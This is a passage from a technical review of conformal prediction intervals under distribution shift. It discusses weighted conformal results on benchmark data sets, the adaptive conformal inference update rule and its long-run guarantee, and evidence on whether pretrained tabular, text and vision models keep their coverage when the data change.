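| Naval turbine | 130 | 0% | 100% | no answers |
| Turbofans | 203 | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air sensor | 125 | 0% | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, the method worked as intended. On the six data sets where the true ratio is known, ordinary conformalised trees covered 91% on average and 83% in the worst group. With weights, coverage was 95% on average and 92% in the worst group, counting only the cases that received an answer. The method often refused to answer on small data sets because too few calibration cases resembled the new ones. Errors in the estimated ratio don't explain the refusals, since using the exact ratio led to slightly more of them, 28% compared with 26%.

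Under hard shift, the method gave no interval for 85% of cases on average, and for 98% on the five extrapolation data sets. This is the right response because the old data contain no cases in the new range, so the true ratio there is infinite. A classifier can still assign a finite ratio, and the method then gives an interval that has no basis. On the concrete data set, it gave intervals for only about eight cases per run, and a third of those intervals missed the true value.

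Weighting can't correct a changed relation between input and target. The weights depend only on the inputs, while the calibration scores come from the old relation. If the inputs keep the same distribution while their relation to the target changes, every weight is 1, and the method returns the ordinary conformal interval. On the turbofan and air-sensor data, the weighted intervals covered 97% and 95% of the cases where the method gave an interval, but no theorem explains this coverage, and it might not recur on other data.

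Such a change can be hard to anticipate, as it was with the air sensor. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the earlier range. In one run, the deep ensemble covered at least 93% of held-out hours from before December but only 77% to 84% in each month from December to March, a drop that could not be seen in tests on the earlier months.

### Adjusting intervals as labels arrive

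If the true values become known soon after each prediction, a program can widen the intervals after misses and narrow them after hits. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this. At time t, the interval uses a miss rate αₜ in place of α. Once the target is known, the rule updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval missed its target and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and widens the next interval, while each hit raises αₜ by 0.005. These changes cancel out when the intervals miss one target in ten.

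This holds for any sequence of data. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌T₊₁) / (γT)

If αₜ falls to zero or below, the next interval is infinite and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ reaches 1, the next interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After 1,000 steps with the values above, the average miss rate is within 2 percentage points of 10%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that the result doesn't need exchangeability.

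However, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run. Three misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.1 to −0.035, which makes the next interval infinite, and an infinite interval always counts as a hit. A method that gave infinite intervals 90% of the time and empty ones otherwise would also have the right average. Coverage over shorter periods is harder to control. The 2021 analysis of how closely αₜ follows a changing ideal value assumed a known amount of change, a particular random process and a model that is never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops all three assumptions.

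The main practical limit is that the method needs labels. Electricity demand is known within hours, but an engine's remaining life is known only when the engine fails. Lawal and colleagues suggest using the air-sensor data to test how many labels the method needs after a change. In that experiment, a certified instrument stood next to the cheap sensor throughout. People mostly buy cheap sensors for places without such an instrument, so no labels would be available there.

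### Whether larger pretrained models do better

Pretraining could help in principle, because a model that has seen many data sets may have learned how relationships between variables usually continue beyond the range of a single data set. Most published tests of this measure something other than interval coverage.

Ziomek and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to predict the score of an Amazon review and a variance for that score. Its NLL was 0.66 on new Amazon reviews and between 1.54 and 1.72 on reviews from Google Play, TripAdvisor and Yelp. TrustMix reduced the NLL on those three sites to between 1.35 and 1.47, hardly better than plain variance scaling. Pretraining on text didn't prevent the NLL from rising on the other sites, but the experiment didn't include a network without pretraining, so it can't show how much pretraining helped.

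*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained tabular models, including several versions of TabPFN and TabICL, on three classification tasks. The test cases came from another region, another income group or a population with different outcome rates. Average accuracy, measured by how well the models rank cases, fell on all three tasks. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually also more accurate on the new data, but their accuracy didn't fall by less. This suggests that better pretraining improves accuracy on familiar data more than it reduces the drop when the data change.

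A higher starting point would still help intervals, but it isn't guaranteed. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in nine examples without a deliberate shift, TabPFN's own prediction regions covered between 88% and 94.5% of targets, while conformal versions covered about 95%. Forecasting models are often used on unfamiliar series, and the coverage of TimesFM-3's intervals, as described earlier, varied widely across kinds of series.

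Architecture may also matter. *WQLCP* (2025) compared image classifiers whose conformal prediction sets should contain the true label 90% of the time. Under shift, vision transformers lost less coverage than ResNets, the family that Gustafsson and colleagues used, but their coverage still fell below 90%. A direct test for regression would be to train pretrained models of several sizes on the same restricted range and measure how often their intervals contain the targets beyond it.
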